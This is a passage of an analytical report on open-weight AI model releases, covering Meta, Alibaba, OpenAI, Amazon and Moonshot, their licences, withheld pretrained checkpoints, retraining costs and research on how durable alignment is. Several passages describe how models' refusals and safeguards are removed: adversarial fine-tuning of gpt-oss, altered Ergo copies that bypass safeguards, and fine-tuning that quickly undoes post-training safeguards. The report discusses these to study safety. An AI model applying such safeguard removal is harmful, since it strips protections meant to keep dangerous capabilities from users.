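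Meta also had competitive reasons to return to open weights. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, notes that Zuckerberg presented open releases as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models were getting close to the American frontier. She suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support. The essay contains requests to Washington, including fewer restrictions on training data and protection for distillation. A company that releases open models can make those requests more easily.

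Meta had also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that they would come within a few weeks, but they took more than nine. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October under a licence with limited commercial terms, and did not mention a pretrained checkpoint. Outsiders could download the weights from Hugging Face, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the release did not depend on a single distributor.

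Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. By the formula used earlier for training compute, full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes

6 × 42 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about a third more than for a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights. Memory is the greater obstacle, because the machines have to hold all 816 billion parameters. Meta says that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each can run the model. That leaves room for about 10 bits per weight, which is far too little for full fine-tuning, so most retrainers would have to rent specialised machines.

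The October release also bears on Wang's safety explanation. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training and reported that the model met its thresholds for release. But if dangerous biological knowledge in the weights ruled out an open release in April, more refusal training would not have removed that knowledge.

Meta's later tests may have shown that the finished model was less dangerous than the early training results had suggested. Meta may also have changed the underlying model in ways it did not describe in the announcement, or become willing to accept more risk. The first two possibilities would support Wang's account, and the third would suggest that the April decision depended less on a fixed safety limit than he implied.

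### Whether competition brought Meta back

On a hopeful reading, competition brought Meta back to open weights. After Meta closed its best model, other developers kept releasing theirs, and Meta didn't want to leave them the market for open models. The prominence of Chinese rivals in Zuckerberg's essay supports this reading. The October release does too, because Siegler had expected smaller and less capable open versions, but Meta released a version of the model that had been its most advanced product two months earlier.

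Axios reported Meta's plan for open versions before Muse Spark launched, so a loss of users after the closure can't be what first persuaded Meta to plan them. Competition could still have shaped the plan, and it may explain why Meta carried it out. If so, Meta's return to open weights depended on DeepSeek, Moonshot and others continuing to release their own. Had they stopped too, Meta might have lost interest or might have taken the chance to become the main supplier, and we can't tell which from this episode.

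It also provides little evidence that retraining restrained Meta's choice of values. The accounts of Meta's motives concern rivals, investors and policy, not users leaving because of Muse Spark's positions.

There is stronger evidence for the other reading, that Meta grants access when and where it suits the company. After the August essay, Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that labs that train advanced models without releasing them are "quite dangerous". The Next Web reports that he added in the same interview, "It's not that everything we do is open source either." By release he evidently meant letting people use a model, which Meta can do without publishing weights. Meta kept Muse Wonder, the tier above Muse Spark, closed.

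Meta also chose the delay. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, and version 1.2 was on sale by 10 August. The open weights therefore arrived between nine and fourteen weeks after the corresponding product. Zuckerberg writes in the August essay that even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had argued that releasing a model gave little away because competition was so intense. A delay of two or three months lets Meta sell a model while it is newest and still release it while it is useful to others, though Meta has not said that this was the purpose.

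A model one tier down and a few months old is still good enough for many retrainers, but the arrangement gives them no assurance that Meta will release the next one. In the August essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. The directors could use that power to stop a release that management wanted, but not to require one.

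Competition probably explains why Meta returned to open weights, while Meta's discretion explains which models it released and when. Meta has not consistently opened its small models and kept its large ones closed. On 9 November 2026 it launched Muse Ember, its smallest Muse model, which it offers through its own service at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The announcement, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), does not mention downloadable weights. Meta could still release them later, as it did for Muse Spark, but for now it is selling access to Muse Ember while giving away the weights of a much larger model.

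## Alibaba: closed Qwen flagships, then open weights under a new licence

Meta went sixteen months between open releases. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the base for most new derivatives, never left so long a gap. It kept releasing small and medium-sized models while keeping its largest ones closed. When it opened the largest in August 2026, it left out some features and attached a stricter licence. These limits on the largest models matter a good deal to anyone who wants to retrain one and sell the result, but a count of open releases would show almost none of them.

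### Qwen's releases from 2024 to 2026

Alibaba built its following among developers largely with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, though not every early model had it. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024), dated 19 September 2024, the month of Qwen 2.5, sets the company's own terms. The Max flagships were closed. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would open Qwen2.5-Max, but it had not done so when it released Qwen3-Max that September.

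Qwen3-Max had about a trillion parameters, and Alibaba Cloud offered it through a chat service and a paid API. Alibaba withheld the weights only at the top of its range. In the same month it published the weights of several smaller models, some of which handled images and sound. The table shows the main open releases from then on, as listed on Qwen's project page.

| Model family | Release dates | Sizes, in billions of parameters |
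|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 11 September 2025 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16 February to 2 March 2026 | 397, 122, 35, 27, 9, 4, 2 and 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6 | 16 and 22 April 2026 | 35 and 27 |
| Qwen3.8 | 12 and 14 August 2026 | 2,400 and 27 |

Qwen's lead researcher, Junyang Lin, announced his resignation on X on 4 March, Beijing time, two days after the last of the Qwen3.5 models appeared. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, describes him as key to the open releases from 2024 onwards. Citing the Chinese news site 36Kr, Willison reports that others also left, including the leaders of Qwen's coding models and of its post-training research. Many younger researchers resigned the same day, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke to the staff at an emergency meeting that afternoon. Willison suspected that the trigger was a reorganisation that put a researcher from Google's Gemini team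 in charge, but he had not confirmed it.

From late March, Alibaba kept the weights of its strongest new models closed. The DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the weights of one of them, Qwen3.7-Max, were not open, "like other top-tier Qwen models since late 2025".

Alibaba had closed Qwen3-Max six months before Lin left, and it opened a model of the same class five months after, so his departure does not explain the closed models well. The resignations are better evidence that a company's open releases can depend on a few employees who believe in them. Outsiders have no way to keep those employees in their jobs.

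On 12 August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, its first open model in the Max class. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. In Qwen's own tests, the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, solved 56.6% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 21.6% for Qwen3.7-Max. Two days later Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0.

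Alibaba has kept developing the Qwen line. The directory entry *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) lists a newer version of the hosted flagship, dated 2 September and marked proprietary. By 9 September the cloud host Vultr was also listing Qwen3.8 Flash Next, a 125-billion-parameter model that uses 6 billion parameters for each token. So at least other hosts were still getting new medium-sized Qwen models after August.

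### Why Alibaba closed its flagships and then opened one

Alibaba has explained little of this in public. On the model card, the page that accompanies the download, it mentions the wide adoption of its earlier open Qwen models and recommends its paid service. It calls the hosted Qwen3.8-Max the "official version" and says it has more features than the download. The free weights therefore serve partly as an advertisement for the paid service.

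Journalists have mostly given commercial explanations. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) presents the smaller model as a way of finding customers. Developers build on it for free, and those who later need the flagship use Alibaba's cloud service or, if they are big enough, negotiate a licence. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) treats the new licence as protection for that cloud business. A companion Forkast article explains that Alibaba used to charge for access through its cloud but charged no licence fee to people who ran the models themselves. Rival hosts could therefore undercut Alibaba.

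This would also explain why Alibaba gave the two August models different licences. Many customers can run a 27-billion-parameter model on their own machines, so Alibaba could not have sold them much hosting anyway. Hardly any can run one with 2.4 trillion parameters, so the rest have to rent it, and Alibaba would like to be their provider.

The same motive fits the closed period, since keeping a flagship closed is the simplest way to keep rival hosts out. It does not explain why Alibaba then opened one, but competition may. Moonshot had released the weights of its Kimi K3 in July, also with a revenue limit, and Forkast sees Alibaba as following that example. Forkast also suggests that Alibaba wanted to show its strength before governments tightened their rules on exporting AI. It reports that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong and 4.5% in New York, so investors did not seem to expect the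 release to cost the company much money.

### Five ways to withdraw part of a model

A developer can give less away without ending its releases altogether. Alibaba has done this in at least five ways, which affect retrainers differently.

Alibaba can hold back the larger sizes of a model. Qwen3.5 came in eight sizes, but Qwen3.6 came in only two, neither above 35 billion parameters. Anyone who wanted to retrain a large Qwen model had to use the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 for 177 days, from 16 February until 12 August. For the fine-tuning check, this is close to a six-month pause in releases, even though the two small Qwen3.6 models published in the meantime were good.

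When developers keep one tier of their product range closed, it is often the largest model, though Meta's closed Muse Ember is its smallest Muse model. Alibaba's top tier was also its largest, and it stayed closed for about eleven months, from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.8.

The hosted Qwen3.8-Max accepts images, but the downloadable version handles only text. Retrainers who object to how the hosted model describes photographs of a protest, for example, can't retrain it to describe them differently. They could try to add vision to the downloadable version, which takes far more work than an ordinary fine-tune, or use the 27-billion-parameter model, which understands images and video.

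The open flagship also lacks some smaller features of the hosted version. Qwen warns that it reasons at length before every answer and that users cannot switch this off, as they can in the hosted version. An operator who offers a retrained copy as a public chatbot therefore has to pay for that reasoning even on simple messages. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is less of a problem. The DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the hosted version's million-token window among the omissions, but according to the model card, the open model's native length is 262,144 tokens and users can extend it to about 1.01 million. Alibaba also published only the finished assistant, not the pretrained checkpoint.

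Alibaba can keep its hosted service ahead of retrained copies by delaying releases, even if it withholds no feature permanently. When it updated its hosted flagship on 2 September, the weights it had published on 12 August did not change. A retrained copy of those weights has to compete with the current hosted version, and Alibaba decides when, or whether, to release the newer weights.

The fifth measure is the licence, which can prevent some people from using the files even when the developer leaves them available to download.

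Sheer size limits retrainers as well, though Alibaba presumably did not choose it for that purpose. At 16 bits per weight, 2.4 trillion parameters take up

2.4 trillion × 2 bytes = 4.8 terabytes

which would fill the memory of sixty Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before anyone has made room for the training itself. Compression and LoRA both help. Even so, the organisations best able to retrain and serve such a model are fairly large businesses, and they are the ones the new licence is aimed at.

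### Licences that depend on revenue

The new Qwen licence makes the model free for most users but requires a separate agreement from some large businesses. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares it to the permissive MIT licence, with conditions for big businesses added. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit Qwen. A company that runs a "model as a service" or "AI work assistant" business needs a separate licence once its total revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve consecutive months. eWeek reports that internal use is exempt, as are certain single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity.

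According to Forkast, the Qwen licence also counts giving other people access to fine-tuning as "model as a service", a term that usually means selling access to a running model. A service like Tinker would then need Alibaba's agreement once its owner's revenue passed the limit. Retrainers far too small to reach the limit could still lose the service they rely on.

On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for coding and office tasks. Amazon ranks it first among American open-weight models on the seven coding benchmarks the company reports. Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) explains that the licence lets users fine-tune, change, pass on and sell the model as long as the licence accompanies every copy. A business that offers the model to others through a programming interface or a hosted endpoint needs a separate contract with Amazon if its corporate group's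 total revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. A large company would therefore need a contract even if hosting were a small part of its business. According to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* (2026), Amazon applies the same rule to customised versions.

Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open are vaguer, at least in its announcement. Meta writes that they "allow many developers to use the model for free", but gives no threshold. It names seven companies that already offer the model through their own interfaces, including Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI, so large hosts can evidently reach agreements with Meta.

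| | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3.8-27B) | Qwen3.8-Max licence | Muse Model License | Amazon Ergo licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may fine-tune | Anyone | Anyone, though large fine-tuning services need an agreement | Developers generally; Meta recommends tools for it | Anyone, but not in order to defeat the model's safeguards |
| Who may serve the result to others | Anyone | Anyone below the limit; above it, only exempt kinds of service | "Many developers" without charge | Anyone, except hosts above the limit |
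| Revenue at which a separate agreement is needed | None | Over $50 million in 12 months | No figure in Meta's announcement | Over $20 million in 12 months, counting affiliates |
| Whether the licensor can revoke rights already granted | No | Not covered in press accounts | Not covered in Meta's announcement | Not covered in press accounts |

Only Apache 2.0 is clear about whether the licensor can revoke it. Its copyright licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so Alibaba's new terms of August 2026 had no effect on models it had already released under Apache. A company that built its product on one of those models can keep retraining and selling it indefinitely, although it can lose the patent rights that come with the licence if it sues over patents in the work.

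Before depending on a model under a custom licence, a business would want to check whether the licensor can end the licence at will and what counts as a breach. A user who breaks the conditions may lose the right to use the model, even if the licensor has promised never to end the licence for any other reason.

Ergo's conditions show how the second point could affect values. The licence forbids deliberately getting round the model's safeguards, and Cornelißen notes that altered versions which do this were on Hugging Face within a day or so of the release. Anyone who uses them is in breach. KBY Technologies reports that Amazon permits some retraining of safety behaviour, for instance for content moderation, but considers the boundary badly drawn. Changing the views the model expresses on immigration is probably allowed, but retraining it to answer medical questions that Amazon trained it to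 refuse may not be, depending on whether the refusal counts as a safeguard.

KBY Technologies also points out that Amazon cannot see what people do with a model on their own servers, and regards the clause as more a statement of intent than a control. That is right for private use, but a retrained model has to be public to compete with closed ones, and a public service is easy to find and sue.

### Two retrainers with the same aim

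Suppose a non-profit with an annual income of $3 million and a company with revenue of $50 million both dislike how a model answers questions about immigration. Each retrains the model, keeps its refusals of dangerous requests, and offers the result to the public.

Neither needs anyone's permission to start from Qwen3.8-27B, and the terms stay the same however large the company grows. They have to keep the licence and copyright notices with any copies they distribute. At the Tinker prices quoted earlier, training a Qwen model of this size on 100 million tokens costs about $410.

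The non-profit is far below the revenue limit for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model. The company's revenue is exactly $50 million, and it may go ahead for now because it needs a separate licence only if its revenue exceeds that amount. The limit applies to total revenue, so one more sale would put the company over it, even if the sale had nothing to do with AI. Whether it would then need the licence depends on the service it offers. Selling other developers access to its retrained model would count as running a model as a service, and an assistant that drafts reports and writes code would probably count as an AI work assistant. A chatbot meant only for discussing politics might be exempt because it isn't a productivity tool, though few companies would want their business to depend on that reading.

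The company is $30 million over the Ergo licence's limit, so it needs Amazon's agreement to sell access through a programming interface. Cornelißen gives a support chat inside a company's own software as an example of a permitted use. A general chatbot, into which the public can type anything, falls between selling access and running a support chat, so the company would be wise to ask Amazon. For Muse Spark Open, the non-profit is presumably among Meta's "many developers", while the company would have to look up the commercial terms.

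So the non-profit gets through every licence. Its difficulty is the cost of running the model. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the instructions Cornelißen cites. If each chip rents for $4 an hour (an assumed price), one such machine costs

8 × $4 × 8,760 hours ≈ $280,000 a year

or about 9% of the non-profit's income, and a popular service would need several.

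The Ergo licence allows the non-profit to publish the retrained weights for commercial hosts to serve. Any host with revenue above $20 million would need a contract with Amazon, however, because the host would be the one offering the model to others. The non-profit could also rent bare machines and run the service itself, since Amazon lets users run Ergo on other companies' clouds. It would then stay within the free terms but have to pay for the machines.

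Large charities and universities may not be exempt either, because the limit in the Ergo licence depends on gross revenue, not on profit or on what the model earns. A university with an income of $500 million might need an agreement to offer others a retrained Ergo through a hosted endpoint, even free of charge.

### A fee or a veto

How much a revenue gate weakens the fine-tuning check depends on what Alibaba, Meta or Amazon asks for when a large business applies for a licence. If the licensor asks only for money, retraining becomes more expensive for that business but remains possible, and users still get a model with different values. But the licensor can also refuse, or require the model to keep certain behaviour, which gives it some of the control it would have over a closed model. None of the press accounts of the Qwen or Ergo licences mentions a condition on behaviour, and the commercial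 motives described above suggest that the licensors would ask for fees. A large business that planned to attract customers away from Alibaba's own assistant would still need Alibaba's permission.

There is also an argument for the revenue limit. Alibaba kept its flagships closed while it released other models under free licences, and it opened one only when it could charge the largest users. If it would otherwise have kept that flagship closed, retrainers gained from the new licence, since all but the largest can now work with a much stronger Qwen model than before. Income from licences would also give Alibaba a reason to publish its next flagship. The argument would be weaker if Alibaba moved its smaller models to the same terms, because it was already releasing those without a revenue limit.

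For a business above the limits, the safest course at present is to retrain a model with an irrevocable licence, even though it will be smaller or older. The choice of large models without such limits has narrowed quickly. Alibaba, Meta and Amazon each released their strongest open-weight model on restricted commercial terms within the same four months, and a company that objects to one of these licences will find similar restrictions in the other two.

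## OpenAI's gpt-oss: open weights without the pretrained checkpoint

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, two models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, without the pretrained checkpoint, a year before Alibaba did the same with its largest Qwen model. A company of any size can retrain gpt-oss and sell the result, but it has to start from a model whose behaviour OpenAI has already shaped in post-training. How much this limits retraining depends on how firmly pretraining and post-training each fix a model's values.

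### What OpenAI trained into gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller one has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. On several of OpenAI's reasoning and coding tests, the larger model scored close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models at the time.

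OpenAI post-trained both models with reinforcement learning much like that used for o3, another closed model, and says this gave them a personality similar to ChatGPT's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the aim was to align them with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss therefore starts with a model that has roughly the same values as OpenAI's commercial products.

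Some of those values concern whose instructions take priority. When instructions conflict, gpt-oss is trained to follow the system message first, then the developer who built the application, then the user. This suits a business that wants its own rules to override its customers' requests. Someone who thinks the user should come first would have to undo that training and teach the model a new order.

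The format of the weights is a practical nuisance too. OpenAI did the post-training with most weights stored at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. A fine-tuner who wants to update every weight would usually store them at 16 bits, which takes

117 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 234 gigabytes

before making any room for the training itself. Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, predicted that researchers would find the two models hard to use and would stay almost entirely with Qwen. What they want, it argues, are base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters that use all their weights for every token.

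OpenAI's training run for the larger model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate used earlier for Olmo 3, that is $4.2 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Outsiders could not recreate the missing checkpoint even if they spent that much, because OpenAI has not published the training data.

OpenAI's developer page *gpt-oss* describes open-weight models as "freely available base models that you can fine-tune or run locally". This wording can mislead, because "base" here means a model that other people build on, which can be a finished assistant.

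In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content, but they were fine-tuned from gpt-oss and involved no new pretraining. The releases OpenAI lists between 9 July and 4 November 2026 include GPT-6 Astra and several smaller related models, but no open-weight model.

### Who publishes the pretrained checkpoint

Developers differ in whether they publish the pretrained checkpoint, and one developer may publish it for only some sizes of a model. In *Interconnects*, Lambert corrected his article on Qwen3 because he had missed that Alibaba withheld the base models for the 32-billion-parameter version and the large mixture-of-experts version. He considered their absence important for research. The list below omits some models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron models.

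| Release | Date | Pretrained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Published |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Published for smaller sizes only |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | Published |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Withheld |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Published |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2025 | Published, with intermediate checkpoints |
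| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters (Alibaba) | August 2026 | Withheld |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | Not mentioned in Meta's announcement |

A few rows can't establish a trend, but Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* also reports that fewer open developers are releasing base models. It connects this with a change in post-training, as methods for turning a base model into a capable agent are becoming as secret as large-scale pretraining methods became a few years ago. With fewer people trying to train a whole model themselves, developers have less reason to invest in the material those people would need.

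Meta may also have had a commercial reason. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta staff, mentions that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the newer Muse Spark 1.3. A rival with the pretrained checkpoint could have done its own post-training on the base model of Meta's next product.

One safety argument for withholding the checkpoint is that a pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse anything. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to get past its refusals. It therefore fine-tuned the larger model for harmful use before the release. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" capability threshold in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched the fine-tuned version without special training.

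Those results suggest that withholding the checkpoint gives little protection against a determined attacker, who could remove the released model's refusals anyway. It does stop a casual user from downloading a model that was never trained to refuse. But OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data, so the unpublished checkpoint would have the same gaps in its knowledge as the released model.

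### Starting from an assistant or from a base model

Suppose a religious school wants an assistant that answers moral questions based on the school's tradition. It can train gpt-oss on example conversations about those questions. The model should keep most of its ability to reason, write code and search the web, but it will also keep much of the behaviour that the examples don't cover, such as how it discusses politics and what it refuses to do. The school will find this behaviour only if it tests for it.

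A base model has no such leftovers, but the school would have to train it in everything that makes an assistant useful, from following instructions to refusing dangerous requests. For a model the size of Olmo 3, the computing alone would cost about $440,000. The resulting model would probably also reason less well than gpt-oss, because OpenAI has not published the data and methods it used for reinforcement learning.

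The school may object to something the model learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues added documents in the last tenth of base-model training, which changed how often their models chose misaligned actions. A tenth of the training run for the larger gpt-oss would take 210,000 chip-hours and cost about $420,000, not including post-training. No one knows whether so short a stretch would work as well on a model much larger than theirs.

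The school could train a finished assistant on such documents, but this would undo only some of OpenAI's post-training, and the school would have to repeat the assistant training afterwards. One outside researcher has trained the smaller gpt-oss to behave more like a base model again, as VentureBeat reported in *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base model*. But only OpenAI can compare that model with the original checkpoint to see how much of the post-training is left.

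### Whether models return to their pretraining

If later training tends to push a model back to its pretrained behaviour, OpenAI's post-training does little to hinder retraining, and the school's own changes may also be easy to undo. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and test for it in two ways.

The first experiment fine-tuned a base model on one dataset and saved it at three successive points. Each saved version answered new prompts. Later versions were then trained on the answers of earlier ones, which moves the model backwards, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones, which moves it forwards. The experiment was repeated with three Llama models and three datasets, one each for general instructions, truthfulness and safety.

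Training a model back towards an earlier version gave a lower loss (prediction error) than training it forwards in all 27 comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 moving between the first and third versions on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards. Other gaps were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss is also rather indirect evidence that a model tends to revert, because the two directions use different texts and an earlier version's answers may be easier to predict.

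The second experiment is easier to interpret. Ji and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews positively, using between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, and then trained them on smaller numbers of negative ones. The models trained on the most positive examples started with the highest scores, and their scores fell fastest. After the early drop, the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern with safe and unsafe conversations. The early drop was steeper in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, and steeper in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had been pretrained on more text.

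Ji and colleagues explain this by comparing training with data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a small amount of new data worsens the compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, which feel the same force but stretch by different amounts:

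k₁ × Δl₁ = k₂ × Δl₂

Here k is a spring's stiffness and Δl is how far it stretches. In the analogy, stiffness represents the amount of data, and stretch represents how much worse the model fits those data. Olmo 3 had about 130 times as many pretraining tokens as post-training tokens, so the same disturbance would worsen its fit to the post-training data about 130 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

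The figure of 130 shouldn't be taken literally. The theorem treats all the data as one collection, but developers train on the datasets in sequence, and the data a model sees last often influences it more than its share of the tokens would suggest. The proof also assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. Because of the cost, they did not test elasticity across full pretraining and post-training.

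*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account by identifying the fine-tuning examples that do most to bring back the old behaviour. It finds that these are examples with large gradients, on which the aligned model's predictions are far from the target answers. This suggests that a retrainer who wants to change one set of answers may disturb the others less by using examples written roughly in the parent model's style.

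If elasticity holds for models like gpt-oss, it helps retrainers at first, because later training most easily removes the values that OpenAI added in post-training. The missing checkpoint therefore matters less than it might seem to. However, the school's values would be just as easy to remove. If the school published its model and an accountant fine-tuned a copy to process invoices, that copy could lose some of the school's changes and move towards whatever the model learned in pretraining. Neither the school nor the accountant can check what that was, because they don't have the pretrained version of gpt-oss.

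### What a developer can fix by choosing the pretraining data

A developer could also try to make a choice permanent by selecting the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge of dangerous biology. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them first filtered out documents on the subject. A list of key terms flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed flagged documents from the last part of the training data, and the researchers kept those it approved. Filtering needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

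The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the subject removed from their training data, they scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer separately. The models still resisted learning the subject when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about it. The researchers put this resistance at more than ten times that of the best safeguards added in post-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the leading post-training safeguards.

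These are small models, weaker than others of their size, and the tests measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The 305 million tokens are also only 0.06% of the amount used in the models' pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues point out that longer fine-tuning would cost very little, and expect good training data to be the scarcer resource. The makers of the dataset they used had spent over $200,000 on it and its tests.

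For values, the more important finding is that removing toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, as other researchers had done, did not reliably make models more resistant to later tampering. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model can't work out precise scientific facts without seeing the few documents that contain them, but can easily relearn a tendency, such as being rude or holding to a set of principles, because a tendency doesn't require precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer can't make a political leaning permanent just by deleting the texts that argue against it.

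Deleting facts could still have political effects. If a developer removed every account of a massacre from the training data, a retrainer who wanted honest answers about it would first have to teach the model what happened. This should be easier than in the biology experiment, because histories are cheap and public. The retrainer could also include the accounts in the prompt with each question, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use information provided that way.

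Adding text to the pretraining data may make a model's values last better than removing text does. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI, and these still made a large difference after post-training. O'Brien and colleagues added synthetic documents containing deliberately false biology and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. This fits their distinction between tendencies and knowledge, because they wanted to suppress knowledge, while Tice and colleagues wanted to change a tendency. A developer that wanted its values to last would therefore do better to write documents in favour of them. Outsiders with neither the data nor the pretrained checkpoint would have trouble finding out that the developer had done so.

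### When a finished assistant is enough

Most people who want to change a model's values probably don't need the pretrained checkpoint. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to undo the political leanings that Liu and colleagues had trained into their models. Retrainers also have more reason to start from a finished assistant as reasoning training gets harder to reproduce, because starting from the pretrained checkpoint means losing the developer's reasoning training along with the values.

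OpenAI's own practice supports the same conclusion. It made *gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) from the finished gpt-oss models, even though it has the pretrained checkpoint. These classifiers take a policy written by the operator and judge messages by it, so the operator can change the policy without any training. But the task is narrow, and there was no reason for OpenAI's existing post-training to interfere with it.

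Retrained DeepSeek models have had more mixed results. Microsoft and Perplexity each published a version intended to be less censored. Lambert compared them using SpeechMap, a project that puts controversial requests to many models and records which ones they answer. He writes that such versions generally do better on topics sensitive in China and often worse on others. On American political speech, the two versions were only slightly more permissive than the originals, and Microsoft's refused outright more often than any other model based on DeepSeek V3.

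This result could count for or against retraining. DeepSeek's own chat model was already among the most permissive in the comparison on American politics, so there was less to change. Lambert also thinks Microsoft may have wanted a more cautious model on some subjects. Still, the school should expect this result, because fine-tuning changes the answers it targets, and its effects elsewhere may be small or unwelcome. A personality, which shows in every answer, is harder to measure and to replace completely than a position on one issue.

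A user who distrusts the whole training process needs more than a finished assistant. Lambert reports that many Western companies won't use Chinese models even on their own machines, mainly because they fear that Chinese values could influence their systems indirectly. He argues that a developer can't fully reassure them without releasing the training data. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the concern, because the companies are worried about effects they haven't thought to test for. A pretrained checkpoint would help somewhat by letting them compare the model before and after post-training, but to examine the rest of the training process they would need a fully open model such as Olmo 3.

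Researchers lose the most when developers withhold their pretrained checkpoints. Bhatia and colleagues could measure how much supervised fine-tuning changes a model's values because Meta and Alibaba had published base models for Llama 3 and the smaller sizes of Qwen3. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same experiment on gpt-oss. If more developers follow OpenAI, outsiders will have to use older or smaller models to study how strong models acquire their values, and people who retrain models will know less about what their own training leaves unchanged.

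## Kimi K3: how governments could stop releases

Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI each decided for themselves what to publish, but a government can overrule such decisions. In July 2026 both the American and Chinese governments were considering doing so. The immediate cause in Washington was Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI that came close to the best closed models and was about to become free to download. Neither government banned open releases, but both have since moved towards controls that could slow or prevent later ones.

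### A download close to the best closed models

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, according to The Wire China (2026). It was a little weaker on broader tests. *China Focus* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost a third as much as Fable 5. Moonshot published the weights and a technical report on 27 July. At 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model yet.

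Moonshot had a practical reason to publish the weights. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own machines, while Moonshot still sells access itself. He thinks American limits on chip sales to China make this strategy more attractive, though they don't fully explain it.

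### Why Washington threatened a ban and then dropped it

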